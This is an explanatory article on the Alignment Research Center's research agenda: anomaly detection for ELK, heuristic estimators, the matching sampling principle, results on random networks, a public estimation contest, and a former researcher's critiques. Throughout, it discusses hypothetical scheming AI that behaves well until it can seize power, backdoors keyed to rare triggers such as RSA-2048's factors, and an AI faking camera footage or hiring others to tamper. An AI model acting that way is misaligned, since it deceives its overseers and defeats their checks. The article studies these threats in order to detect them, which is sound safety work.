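ARC presented anomaly detection as an approach to ELK. It wrote that examining the "reasons" behind a reporter's answers had been its top candidate in the 2021 report, and that "we have shifted to focusing almost entirely on this approach". In an appendix to that report, Christiano and colleagues had indeed called it "probably the approach to ELK we are currently most excited about", while admitting that it was "pretty vague".

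ARC said it was still aiming for a method that works in the worst case and had not replaced ELK with anomaly detection. It hoped that anomaly detection would also catch an AI that behaves well in training only because it is waiting for a chance to misbehave. But it recommended that experimenters work on anomaly detection rather than directly on ELK, because existing models provide hard examples only of anomaly detection.

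ARC said less about what it had given up. The 2021 report is mostly about other strategies, some of which ARC had called promising. ARC described most of the report's approaches as "alternatives that we are no longer pursuing" in *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* (2024). It didn't say in the 2022 post whether it had made the significant progress it had hoped for by the end of that year.

ARC had made some progress by turning a vague idea into three tasks: defining an explanation, using explanations to detect anomalies, and finding explanations in real models. But the change also made the counterexample test much harder to apply, because a breaker needs a definite strategy to break, and ARC wrote that it didn't yet have "an adequate notion of 'explanation'". The precise strategies had all failed, and the one that survived was too vague to test properly, so its survival is little evidence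 that it works.

ARC suggested another test that people could run on existing models. A defender first chooses a detection method. An attacker then inserts a backdoor by training a model to misbehave whenever it sees a hidden trigger, and the defender uses the chosen method to try to identify which inputs set it off. If defenders won reliably, ARC would become noticeably more confident that researchers can tell different mechanisms inside a model apart.

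Xu told Filan in 2023 that he hoped anomaly detection would solve all of ELK, but thought the most likely outcome was that "we just get nothing". By late 2025, when a visiting researcher wrote *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center*, ARC had reorganised its work around the matching sampling principle, a conjecture about how well researchers can understand a network without running it on many inputs.

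## ARC's second test: explanations of a neural network that match random sampling

ARC's plan for detecting anomalies needed explanations of why a network behaves as it does, but in 2022 ARC couldn't define an explanation or say when one was good enough. It tried several definitions over the next three years, and in 2025 it settled on a comparison with random sampling, which estimates a network's average output by running it on many random inputs and averaging the results. An explanation would be good enough if an algorithm could use it to estimate that average at least as accurately as sampling does, with the same amount of computation.

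### Estimates that respond to arguments

Mathematicians often estimate a quantity long before they can prove anything about it. If they know of no connection between two quantities $X$ and $Y$, they treat the two as independent and assume that $\mathbb{E}[XY] = \mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[Y]$. Christiano, Neyman and Xu named this habit in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022).

The presumption of independence can give the wrong estimate. ARC gives the example of a circuit that outputs 1 only if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both 1 and $x_2$ and $x_3$ are both 1, where each bit is a fair coin toss. Both bits in a pair are 1 a quarter of the time, so treating the pairs as independent gives the circuit a 1/16 chance of outputting 1. But the pairs share $x_2$, so the circuit outputs 1 whenever all three bits are 1, which happens 1/8 of the time. An argument that points out the shared bit can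 correct the estimate without running the circuit.

Christiano, Neyman and Xu wanted an algorithm that could do this in general, which they called a heuristic estimator. It takes a quantity $Y$ and an argument $\pi$, and outputs an estimate $\mathbb{G}(Y \mid \pi)$. Their desiderata included these two:

- **Linearity.** $\mathbb{G}(aX + bY \mid \pi) = a\,\mathbb{G}(X \mid \pi) + b\,\mathbb{G}(Y \mid \pi)$. The estimate of a total is the total of the estimates.
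- **Respect for proofs.** If someone can prove that $Y \geq 0$, there is an argument $\pi$ for which $\mathbb{G}(Y \mid \pi) \geq 0$.

ARC knew of no estimator with all the properties it wanted. It also needed one that would reject misleading arguments, which was harder to write down as a property.

In 2024, ARC added a desideratum based on the law of iterated expectations. In ordinary probability, if a forecaster already expects to raise an estimate tomorrow, the estimate should be higher today. The version for estimators is

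$$\mathbb{G}\big(\mathbb{G}(Y \mid \pi, \pi') \mid \pi\big) = \mathbb{G}(Y \mid \pi).$$

A new argument $\pi'$ may change the estimate, but the direction of the change should not be predictable from $\pi$ alone. This requirement is reasonable, but an estimator that always outputs 0 meets it and is also linear. ARC also considered requiring an average error of zero over a class of problems, but ran into obstacles in both examples it tried.

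### Counting surprise in bits

Surprise accounting, which ARC also introduced in 2024, is a way to measure how good an explanation is:

$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise in the explanation} + \text{surprise left over once it is known}.$$

ARC counts surprise in bits. Training selects one network from many possible networks, and this selection can also be measured in bits. ARC considers a network fully understood when the total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of selection.

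ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026), a collection of tiny trained networks for researchers to explain, includes a worked example. One network has ten parameters. It reads two numbers and reports which is smaller, and it is wrong about once in 13,000 tries. To explain this, ARC's researchers checked:

- the signs of all ten parameters, and whether four of them were larger than 1 in size (14 bits)
- which of two coefficients was larger in each of four regions of the input space (4 bits)
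- that two coefficients agreed to within one part in $2^{11}$ in each of two other regions (22 bits).

From these facts they calculated the error rate almost exactly, which left hardly any surprise. The total was about 40 bits. They judged that training had plausibly needed about that much selection to make the coefficients agree so closely, and were "relatively comfortable" claiming a full understanding.

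The amount of selection was itself an estimate, as the word "plausibly" suggests. In 2024, ARC called surprise accounting an informal framework with many missing details. By 2026, it mostly preferred to compare an estimate's squared error with the computation used, which is easier to work with and closer to its purpose in seeking explanations. ARC also said that matching sampling is generally easier than reaching a full understanding. It therefore made its test more precise partly by making the test less demanding.

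### Rare outputs of small language models

One use for explanations is low probability estimation: estimating how often a model does something so rare that it may never appear in a sample. For example, a model that does something disastrous on one input in a billion will usually pass a test on a million inputs.

ARC tried this on small language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), which estimated how often a model would produce a particular unlikely word or word fragment. A method inspired by heuristic explanations did better than plain sampling. But ARC reported that this method did not beat those based on red-teaming, which search for inputs that cause the rare behaviour and need no explanation of the model. ARC could still point to theoretical cases where such a search fails.

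ARC then moved to simpler networks with random weights, where it could hope to prove theorems. Jacob Hilton described this move in a 2025 talk, *Low probability estimation*.

### The no-coincidence principle

This approach can't work in general if some networks behave in striking ways for no reason. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has suggested that outrageous coincidences don't happen in mathematics, and that anything that looks like one has an explanation. In early 2025, Eric Neyman of ARC proposed a precise version of this idea in *A computational no-coincidence principle*.

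It concerns reversible circuits, which scramble strings of bits without sending two different strings to the same output. Take a circuit $C$ on strings of $3n$ bits, and let $P(C)$ be the claim that no input ending in $n$ zeros produces an output ending in $n$ zeros. If $n$ is 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and each has roughly a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing an output that does too. A typical circuit should therefore have about 1,000 such inputs, and the probability of a circuit having none by coincidence is about $e^{-1000}$.

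Neyman conjectured that there is an efficient checking algorithm $V$ such that

$$P(C) \;\Rightarrow\; V(C, \pi) = 1 \text{ for some short } \pi,$$

while for at least 99 percent of random circuits, no $\pi$ makes $V(C, \pi) = 1$. In other words, whenever the coincidence happens, there is a short reason for it that a computer can check. The 99 percent condition rules out the useless checker that accepts everything.

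A proof of the conjecture would support ARC's belief that explanations exist, and ARC acknowledged that counterexamples to the general principle could be obstacles to its approach. But the conjecture covers a single yes-or-no property of circuits, so a researcher could not use it to test a new method for estimating what a neural network does. In *Competing with sampling*, ARC admitted that it had previously had "no particular benchmark by which to judge our progress".

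### Why knowing the structure helps

ARC motivates its new benchmark with a detector that checks a model's outputs for catastrophes. Suppose the detector flags an output only if three conditions all hold, and each condition holds on one input in a million. Suppose also that someone has worked out from the model's structure that the conditions are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then

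$$10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} = 10^{-18}.$$

You would have to run the model on about $10^{18}$ inputs to expect to see a single catastrophe, which is not feasible. Someone who knows that the conditions are independent can estimate how often each one occurs separately, with about a million inputs for each, or 3 million in total. This gives only a rough estimate, since each condition would turn up about once.

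ARC expects the structure of real networks to be far more complicated than this, and often too complicated for people to understand. An explanation in ARC's sense could be as large as the network and just as unreadable, as long as an algorithm can use it.

### The matching sampling principle

The conjecture that ARC adopted in 2025, the matching sampling principle (MSP), is about a network $M$ with parameters $\theta$. The network takes two inputs, a context $c$ and a random input $x$, and outputs a number. Let $\mu(c)$ be the network's true average output in context $c$, taken over all the random inputs $x$. The MSP states that every architecture $M$ has an estimator, and every $\theta$ has an explanation $\pi$ of length $|\pi| \leq O(|\theta|)$, from which the estimator can calculate an estimate $g(c)$ of that average. Whatever tolerance $\varepsilon > 0$ someone chooses, three conditions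 hold:

1. The calculation takes time at most $O\!\left(\text{Time}(M_\theta)/\varepsilon^2\right)$.
2. The squared error, averaged over contexts, is no larger than sampling's would be:
$$\mathbb{E}_c\!\left[\big(g(c) - \mu(c)\big)^2\right] \leq \varepsilon^2\, \mathbb{E}_c\!\left[\text{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\right].$$
3. The estimator is "mechanistic".

Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.01. The estimator can take as long as running the network on 10,000 inputs, up to a constant factor. Its average squared error must be at most one ten-thousandth of the variance of the network's output, which is the error from sampling 10,000 inputs. The explanation can be no longer than a fixed multiple of the network's size.

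ARC's first attempt had no context $c$. That left only one number to estimate, so the explanation could contain that number and the estimator could copy it. Now suppose $c$ is the first message a customer sends to a chatbot, $x$ is the randomness in the rest of the conversation, and the output is 1 if the chatbot ends up insulting the customer. The probability of an insult then depends on the message. An explanation has no room to list the answer for every possible message, so it has to contain something more general about how the network works.

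ARC requires the explanation to be accurate only on average over random contexts, because some contexts are too hard. For example, a context could be a computer program for the network to run, and the explanation can't describe the structure of a program that someone chooses later.

ARC aims only to match sampling because some facts about a network have no explanation. Suppose a circuit has 100 input bits but only the first ten matter, and its answers on the 1,024 possible settings of those ten are as patternless as coin tosses. An explanation can identify the ten bits, but the estimator still has to run the circuit to count how many answers are 1. If it has time for 512 runs, it can check half the settings and assume that the remaining answers split evenly between 0 and 1. Its expected squared error is about a quarter of sampling's, which is better but not dramatically so. ARC hopes that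 an estimator that never does worse than sampling will do much better on trained networks, because they have a lot of structure.

### The word ARC hasn't defined

Sampling meets the first two conditions, since the second sets the allowed error at sampling's own expected error. Only the third condition therefore makes the MSP a bold conjecture, and it depends on the word "mechanistic", which ARC has not defined.

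ARC does have a rule of thumb, which is that a mechanistic estimator must never assume that the cases it hasn't checked resemble the ones it has. Suppose a network takes 20-bit inputs, a crude argument suggests that its average output is 0, and it outputs 1 on each of 100 inputs that someone tries. Sampling gives an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator with no better explanation counts only the 100 cases it has seen, out of about a million, and estimates 0.0001. If the network always outputs 1, this is far too low. ARC thinks there must then be a short explanation of why it does, and that the estimator needs to be given that explanation.

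ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) gives an example in which a mechanistic estimate is much more accurate than sampling. Each whole number up to $2^{30}$ (about a billion) scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. If someone samples 100 numbers and finds 60 with an even number of factors, the sampling estimate is 0.2. A mechanistic estimator could assume that the two scores are equally likely and that the numbers' scores are independent. The 100 sampled numbers then add 20 to the expected total and the rest add nothing, so the estimate is $20/2^{30}$, or about 0.00000002. If the scores behave like independent coin tosses, the true average is typically about 0.00003 away from zero, and so about that far from the mechanistic estimate. Sampling would need around a billion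 numbers to get that close.

The first assumption is a theorem. The post describes the second as unproven, but notes that it would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, which researchers have since proved with the help of AI, in November 2026. Strictly, the hypothesis implies that the scores cancel out about as well as independent coin tosses would, which is enough for this estimate.

ARC says its opinions about what counts as mechanistic are strong enough to guide its research. That may be true, but because the test depends on those opinions, outsiders can apply only part of it. They can measure an estimator's error and running time, but they have to ask ARC whether the method is mechanistic.

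### Finding the explanation

According to the MSP, a good explanation exists, but that is of little use to a developer who can't find it. ARC therefore has a second version, called "train and explain". It conjectures that for the algorithm $T$ that trains the network, there is an explaining algorithm $E$, with $\text{Time}(E) \leq O(\text{Time}(T))$, that follows the training from the same random starting point and builds up the explanation as the network develops. If the two take equally long, getting an explanation along with the network would double the computation. ARC considers that a small burden for avoiding a catastrophe. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano treats the claim that explanations can be found this quickly as a much riskier bet than the claim that they exist.

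### What ARC has shown for random problems

The first problem ARC solved under the new test was about random half-spaces. A half-space is everything on one side of a flat boundary, which here passes through the origin. Given $k$ random boundaries in $n$ dimensions, the estimator must estimate what fraction of all directions lies on the chosen side of every boundary. This fraction is also the probability that every neuron in a one-layer random network is active.

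ARC's algorithm starts with a function equal to 1 everywhere and brings in one boundary at a time. After each step, the exact function would be too complicated to store, so the algorithm replaces it with the closest low-degree polynomial. It then calculates the final polynomial's average exactly. The obvious way to find each polynomial takes time proportional to $1/\varepsilon^4$, which is too slow to compete with sampling, so ARC had to find a faster one.

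The same approach works for some other random problems. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (2026) covers the number of solutions to a random logical formula (random #3-SAT) and the permanent, a matrix quantity similar to the determinant. The methods for half-spaces and logical formulas match sampling up to logarithmic factors. For permanents of random matrices of 0s and 1s, ARC is "further behind". In 2025 ARC listed permanents of matrices of −1s and 1s as a solved problem, but by May 2026 it called matching sampling on them trivial.

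The most important result so far is about random multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). In an MLP, each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple function to it, often ReLU, which turns negative numbers into 0. ARC said in 2025 that it believed it had an algorithm and was still working on the proof. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues supplied the proof and the experiments in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026).

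Their method is cumulant propagation. Cumulants are summary statistics of a probability distribution. The first-order ones are averages, the second-order ones are variances and covariances, and the higher-order ones measure how far the distribution is from a bell curve. The algorithm starts with the cumulants of the inputs and calculates each layer's cumulants from the previous layer's, without ever running the network on an input.

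The first step is easy to do by hand. If the inputs follow a bell curve, so does the total $z$ that reaches each neuron in the first layer, and if $z$ has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of $\sigma$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(z, 0)] = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.40\,\sigma.$$

In these networks $\sigma$ is about 1.4 in the first layer, so each neuron's average output is about 0.56. Multiplying these averages by the network's weights and adding the results gives the average total input to each second-layer neuron. But those totals only roughly follow a bell curve, and errors build up from layer to layer. The algorithm can reduce these errors by tracking cumulants up to a higher order $K$, which takes more computation.

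For a network of width $n$ (the number of neurons in each layer), the squared error shrinks like $1/n^K$. For small enough error tolerances, the best version of the algorithm takes time $O(n/\varepsilon^2)$ to reach a squared error of order $\varepsilon^2$, while sampling takes $O(n^2/\varepsilon^2)$. At a width of 1,000, that is a factor of about 1,000, before constant factors. The proof covers networks with a fixed number of layers, independent random weights, and polynomials in place of ReLU. The experiments did use ReLU, at a width of 256:

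| Hidden layers | Best versions compared with sampling |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 1,000 times better |
| 4 | About 10 to 100 times better |
| 8 | Worse than sampling at the highest order tested |

These figures count arithmetic operations. Measured by running time, ARC's code is often slower than sampling because nobody has seriously optimised it for the hardware.

The algorithm's advantage over sampling was greatest for rare events. Wu and colleagues changed the last step of a network so that it output 1 only if a value exceeded 3, and gave their algorithm about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take. That many samples are useless for estimating probabilities much below 1 in 5,695. The algorithm's relative error was under 30 percent for probabilities 100 times lower, about 1 in 570,000. They also used the estimates to train a small network to imitate another one. This worked, but slightly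 less efficiently than ordinary training.

ARC had introduced cumulant propagation in 2022, and other researchers had used versions of it that stop at covariances. The new details were which cumulants to track and how precisely to track them. For example, a neuron's variance is much larger than its covariance with another neuron, so a rough approximation that is good enough for covariances is too inaccurate for variances. Wu and colleagues found that without these details, the error stops shrinking as the network gets wider. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) says that ARC discovered the details only because it had reoriented its research around beating sampling. This is good evidence that the new criterion improved the work.

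The result still leaves out the part of the MSP that matters most for alignment. In a random network, the weights play the role of the context $c$, so there are no trained parameters $\theta$ to explain and the explanation $\pi$ is empty.

### A contest that sampling led

In May 2026, ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd invited anyone to improve on these algorithms. ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) allowed any method, including sampling, though ARC "strongly" expected the best possible algorithms for the problem to be mechanistic. AIcrowd gave every entry the same budget of arithmetic operations and ranked entries mainly by squared error.

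The first phase used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, much deeper than those in ARC's paper. The organisers reported in AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) that the best methods tended to be variations of sampling.

*A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), an entrant's survey of the published methods, describes what went wrong with cumulant methods. One team found that ARC's third-order algorithm beat sampling by a factor of 46 at a depth of 4, but by only 1.3 at a depth of 32, where it was also unstable. Another found that a second-order method had about 40 times the error of plain sampling. Henry (2026), in *Stabilizing Cumulant Propagation at Depth 32*, measured almost the same gap between ARC's second-order algorithm and his own sampler. Several teams did find this kind of calculation useful as an aid to sampling. One used it to identify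 neurons that are always on or always off, and devoted its samples to the rest. The survey was written with the help of a language model, and it could not cover the top leaderboard entries because their authors had published nothing.

For the second phase, AIcrowd made the networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep, and said it did so to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error of their algorithm grows at most like $(L/n)^K$, where $L$ is the number of layers. The new dimensions reduce $L/n$ from 1/8 to 1/64, so the third-order error should fall by a factor of about 500. Sampling does not become more accurate, because the new budget still allows about 65,000 samples. One entry that tracked third-order cumulants and part of the fourth order reached the top ten of the public leaderboard in September. Submissions closed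 on 17 October, with the winners due on 15 November.

The first phase doesn't refute ARC's prediction, which was about the best possible algorithm, not the best one people would find in a few weeks. That also makes the prediction very hard to refute. The contest did show that ARC's published methods lose to sampling on deep random networks, as its own paper had suggested they might. ARC also offers a separate prize for the best algorithmic idea. Its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) say that ARC awards the prize at its own discretion and is most interested in methods that are "mechanistic", the same undefined word as before.

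### Trained networks

ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, because every network starts out random. The inductive step would be a way to update the explanation each time training changes the weights.

In 2025, ARC made its first serious attempt to explain a trained network, an MLP with a very wide hidden layer and two layers of weights, only the second of which was trained. Cumulant propagation isn't expected to work here, because training can make some high-order cumulants more important than the low-order ones. ARC instead approximates the network by a polynomial and puts the polynomial's coefficients in the explanation. It believes an algorithm could learn these coefficients while the network trains. The estimator then has to add up an infinite series built from them, and ARC had only partly worked out how to do this fast enough. It described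 the result as "substantial progress", not a solution, and called the setting fairly narrow.

The networks in *AlgZoo* are a harder test, because training sets all their weights. The collection includes transformers, but ARC has spent longest on a family of recurrent networks, which read a list one number at a time and use the same weights at every step. Their task is to find the position of the second-largest number in the list. ARC got these results on three of them:

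| Parameters | Length of list | Network's accuracy | ARC's estimate of that accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | Over 99.99% | Far more efficient than sampling |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | Roughly matches sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | None that competes with sampling |

ARC's researchers partly worked out how the largest of the three networks operates. They found neurons that keep track of the largest number so far, and others that track the largest number with one position left out. From this they built a somewhat larger network by hand that is right 99 percent of the time. But most of the trained network's 16 hidden neurons didn't correspond to anything in the handmade one, and ARC could not turn its partial understanding into an estimate of the trained network's accuracy. The explanation fails ARC's test but might have passed as decent by the standards of most research on the insides of networks,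 which is a point in favour of the test.

ARC wrote that it would consider matching sampling on most of the larger networks in the collection "a major research breakthrough." None of these networks has more than 1,408 parameters. ARC set the 432-parameter network as a public challenge. Because an estimate for one network could be right by luck, ARC asks entrants to add random noise to the weights many times and average the squared error over all the altered networks.

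ARC lacks a general form for explanations of trained networks. Its main idea is compression. If training has given a network some unusual property, the weights should have a shorter description, and the estimator could treat them as a random draw from the networks that fit that description. The trained network would then become a more complicated kind of random network, which ARC has a better idea of how to handle. But ARC doesn't think the idea works quite as stated, because a network might begin by scrambling its own weights with a function that nobody can feasibly reverse, and the structure that matters might be visible only in the scrambled version.

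Even with a good form for explanations, the estimators would need to handle real data, which, unlike the inputs in these experiments, doesn't come with a formula. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* gives its bluntest grade to the work on structure, stating that ARC doesn't have "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand" and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag". The post doesn't specify how long that failure would have to continue.

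## The unsolved parts of ARC's plan, by a former researcher and by ARC itself

David Matolcsi worked as a theorist at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025. Soon after joining, he volunteered to write public explanations of ARC's plans, but he kept putting it off because he never felt he could present Christiano's and Xu's views in a way that would sound right to them. He left because he had come to doubt that the plan could work, and then wrote three posts about the obstacles. ARC supported this work and recommended the posts to its readers in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* (2025).

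Matolcsi gave ARC's full plan a roughly 0 percent chance of working, while his colleagues usually gave it 10 to 20 percent. He compared the project to building a bridge across the Atlantic, with one team laying bricks in Liverpool and another building the approach road in New York. He thought ARC might still discover something useful along the way, and that outsiders should then judge its results by the normal standards of interpretability research. He warned that he had probably misrepresented some of his colleagues' views.

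### Facts that only the data can explain

If someone types "Barack" into GPT-2, an early language model, it continues with "Obama". The full reason includes a presidential election and the events that led to it, none of which are inside the network. Matolcsi calls the link between the two words an empirical regularity, a fact that anyone explaining the network has to take as given.

Matolcsi worried about how far this reasoning could be taken. Someone could equally say that "the model behaves well whenever testers ask it to" is just a pattern in the data. A model that behaves well only while it waits for a chance to seize power would then pass. He noticed that his colleagues often postponed their hardest questions until they had solved this one, and he came to think the project was most likely to fail on this problem.

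Jacob Hilton of ARC replied in 2025 that ARC could aim lower. He thought a formal theory of heuristic explanations that people could convincingly apply to neural networks would probably be useful for something, even if the full plan failed. Matolcsi answered that this goal would also require dealing with empirical regularities, and asked for an example that didn't. After more thought and discussion with others, Hilton wrote that Matolcsi was "basically right", because any model that poses a realistic alignment problem will have learned from real-world data. Hilton still wanted to develop explanations first, because that would make the problem of regularities more concrete, but he agreed that ARC should work on both in parallel to some extent.

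The one exception Hilton had found, which he didn't consider very compelling, was estimating the probability of a precisely defined catastrophe on precisely defined inputs. A commenter hoped to make this more realistic by having a second AI generate the inputs. But developers would have to train the generator on real data, and ARC would then have to explain the generator.

Christiano responded in 2026, after returning to ARC, that its position had changed. In 2025, ARC had expected to treat some facts about computation as inexplicable too, such as a queen being worth nine pawns in chess. Christiano called this "scary", because someone who accepts the queen's value as a brute fact could also accept "the model tells the truth" as one. ARC now wants to explain everything about a computation and accept brute facts only about the data. For example, it should be able to work out from a chess network's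 structure how much less often the network will beat a particular opponent after losing its queen, more accurately than it could by playing many games.

Christiano prefers simpler facts about the data to more complicated ones, rather than setting a fixed cutoff. "Obama follows Barack" takes up a tiny share of a model's parameters. "This model always behaves well when asked" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a learner that favours simple hypotheses would never adopt it as a fact about the data.

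In theory, this answers Matolcsi's question about where to stop, but nobody has shown that it works in practice. Christiano expects ARC to be able to test it quickly once ARC can explain networks in purely computational settings, but in the comments on *Returning to ARC* he wrote that ARC can't yet explain even the simplest networks.

### Deciding what to explain

ARC planned to give its explanation-finding algorithm a fixed budget, set as a percentage of the computation used to train the model. Matolcsi saw no way to make sure the algorithm would spend this budget on the right things, a problem he calls capacity allocation.

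Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has never connected the two. By most standards, an explanation that derives both facts from gravity is better than one that lists them separately. But to find it, the algorithm that searches for explanations would have to rediscover Newton's theory, which the model never learned. The algorithm might run out of compute before reaching the part of the model that plans to deceive people.

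ARC hoped to guide the search with a slow but trustworthy catastrophe detector, by tracing the detector's outputs back to the parts of the model that caused them. Matolcsi knew of no concrete plan for doing this. He compared a strong chess network with a program that plays perfectly by searching every possible continuation. The two often choose the same move, but he couldn't imagine how to match the network's neurons to the steps of a search that takes exponential time.

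One commenter thought Matolcsi was asking for too much. Training automatically determines which facts a language model memorises and which it derives from a theory, the commenter argued, and a good measure of explanation quality might make similar choices automatically. Matolcsi replied that the explainer has a harder job, because it must always find scheming, even when scheming doesn't affect the model's performance, yet ignore countless other things that don't affect it either.

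Christiano conceded that ARC "didn't really have a clear view in 2025". In the new plan, he wrote, explanations don't need capacity allocation. ARC has replaced its single heuristic estimator of a quantity $X$ with a family of estimators

$$\mathbb{G}_m(X \mid \pi),$$

where $m$ is the amount of computation available. Each model gets a single explanation $\pi$, which should help with any typical question about the model, although a very specific question that takes $n$ bits to state may need another $n$ bits of advice. Details with no structure stay out of $\pi$, and the estimator works out more of them as $m$ grows. Nobody has to decide in advance which behaviours deserve an explanation.

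Christiano acknowledged that ARC still has to choose which facts about the data to learn. He proposed learning whatever is needed to predict the model's training loss, because this should cover everything the model could have learned about the world. The explanation could then include the apples and the Moon as separate facts.

Christiano has avoided the choice by promising to explain all the structure a model has learned. He said the changes make the agenda look "a lot more ambitious" and shift the difficulty to its earlier steps. This is still an improvement, because the earlier steps are easier to test. If ARC fails to explain a small network that does a purely mathematical task, it can no longer say that the network's behaviour was a brute fact.

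### Tools, shop workers and other AIs

A model may solve problems well because it uses a Python interpreter, a search engine or human advice. An explanation based on the model's weights can't contain the whole internet, and Matolcsi's colleagues concluded that the explanation only needs to "know as much as the model knows" about these outside resources. Matolcsi couldn't see how this fitted with their aim of explaining why the model succeeds, rather than why it believes it will succeed.

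Christiano replied that ARC does want to explain the actual success, and that the explanation would include facts about the environment, such as "when I type an expression into the calculator, I get an accurate result". ARC would learn these facts from data by training a flexible model to predict them. Christiano said ARC had given this area less attention than the previous two problems, but he felt "pretty good about it overall".

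Matolcsi's next example is harder to deal with. He expects to find food in a shop because the staff are competent and it is their job to stock the shelves, without knowing how they do it. In a world full of agents, a short explanation has to rely on goals in this way. But "the AI wants the cameras to show a diamond, and it is very competent" explains the picture equally well whether the AI guards the diamond or fakes the video. The same problem arises if the AI hires people or builds another AI to do the job.

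Christiano agreed. He wrote that if an AI builds another AI, both the first AI and its owners will be uncertain whether the new one is aligned. ARC would help automated researchers with this problem as it tries to help human ones, but it doesn't promise that all future systems will be aligned. This limit is reasonable, but it doesn't answer the objection, because an AI that wants to fake the video could still leave the faking to someone else, and ARC would still need to tell the difference.

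### False alarms

ARC knew from the start that anomaly detection might flag an honest AI for doing something new. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025), Matolcsi reported a disagreement about how often this would happen. He expected an alarm whenever a burglar brought a slightly different drill. His colleagues expected alarms only for something more outlandish, such as a battle between swarms of nanobots. Nobody had anything close to a working algorithm, so he wasn't sure the disagreement was meaningful.

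ARC's proposed solution uses the fact that tampering, if only partly done, can make cameras show different things. Suppose an honest AI protects the diamond by locking two doors. If it locked only one, a burglar might take the diamond, but every camera would show that it was gone. Now suppose a dishonest AI takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of each of two cameras. If it put up only one photograph, one camera would show a diamond and the other an empty pedestal. Researchers could therefore use the predictor to see what the cameras would show if the AI carried out only some of its planned actions, and reject the plan if the predicted pictures ever disagreed.

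Matolcsi thought this was clever but found several problems with it. A plan with 40 actions has about a trillion possible subsets, though he expected that an efficient search could get around this. A dishonest AI might also hire people to do the tampering. Hiring them could be a single action, and deleting it would remove all the tampering, so the pictures would never disagree. ARC hoped to handle this by deleting parts of the explanation instead of actions, for example "the hired people will cover the second camera". But explanations of honest plans also rely on facts such as constant gravity, and Matolcsi had no idea what the predictor would show if someone deleted such a fact.

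The test could also wrongly flag an honest AI. If a burglar tries to tamper with both cameras, the AI has to defend both, and the pictures disagree if either defence is left out. ARC acknowledged this weakness and had no solution.

Matolcsi also doubted that the method would catch a model waiting to attack. Such a model might behave well in training because that was the best way to gain power in the long run, and later attack for the same reason.

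ARC has since come closer to his view. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026), Michael Winer, speaking only for himself, wrote that nobody had turned anomaly detection into a well-defined conjecture. He couldn't "even begin to articulate" how it would work, though many of his colleagues were still optimistic.

Christiano described a partial substitute in the comments on *Returning to ARC* that wouldn't require defining "the usual reason". ARC could estimate the probability that something would look horribly wrong if people investigated an incident. That probability should jump when a model starts trying to take over, but it might not if the model could take over so thoroughly that investigators would notice nothing. To cover such cases, ARC would need a way to refer to the diamond itself, not just to evidence of it, and Christiano's ideas for this were "far from a complete story".

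### Estimates lost in the noise

Matolcsi's third post has the same title as Hilton's talk, *Low probability estimation*. The post assumes a budget for running a model and a catastrophe detector on only 10,000 inputs.

Suppose an explanation shows that the model does something terrible when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind. Each property appears in two of the 10,000 samples. If the properties are independent, the probability of all three is

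$$\left(\frac{2}{10{,}000}\right)^3 = 8 \times 10^{-12}.$$

But people who write unkind prompts may also tend to write untrue ones. If a tenth of the prompts with one property had all three, the true probability would be 2 in 100,000, or 2.5 million times higher, and the samples would probably still include no such prompt. The correlation comes from the people who write the prompts, so no analysis of the network is guaranteed to find it.

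ARC again answered that its estimates need only be as good as the model's own knowledge. Matolcsi found this reasonable as a defence against scheming, but it gives up on the more ordinary use of estimating how often odd prompts will make a model misbehave. The model probably doesn't know that, so ARC couldn't tell the model's developers either. Matolcsi also never understood what ARC meant by what a model "knows". If it meant the probability that a scheming model privately assigns to its chance to attack, then extracting that number was the ELK problem again.

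ARC could also use the estimates in training, as it proposed in *Competing with sampling*. An attacker searches for kinds of input on which a catastrophe seems relatively likely, and developers train the model to lower the estimate, so the absolute numbers matter less. Matolcsi thought simpler versions of this were promising, but that a scheming model could defeat the method by choosing a rare enough signal.

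His example, which he took from Christiano, is a model that behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that nobody has factored. The model could check the factors by multiplying them. An attacker who doesn't know them can only guess random primes of the right size, and the chance that a guess is correct is less than 1 in $10^{300}$. Even a perfect estimate of the risk would be so small that training against it would have no noticeable effect on the model.

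Matolcsi wrote that ARC acknowledged the problem but had proposed no solution. Hilton listed it among the objections that worried him most, along with false alarms and "the whole minefield of empirical regularities". He said Christiano still seemed to think ARC could resolve all three.

Matolcsi's biggest worry was that the method might not work at all. In early 2025, ARC had few results beyond its experiment on small language models, where its method hadn't beaten the simpler ones. Its later results on random networks weaken this objection, since they include probability estimates for events too rare for sampling. But they don't help with the RSA example, in which the attacker can't find the right inputs.

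### ARC's list of ingredients in 2026

Winer listed what ARC would need to align a powerful AI and said how far it had got with each item:

| Ingredient | State in June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Estimators that work from a network's structure | Exist for several kinds of random problem |
| Tools that find structure during training and pass it to the estimators | No non-trivial problem fully understood |
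| Methods for real-world inputs | Very little concrete work |
| A precise definition of good behaviour to train towards | Very little recent work |
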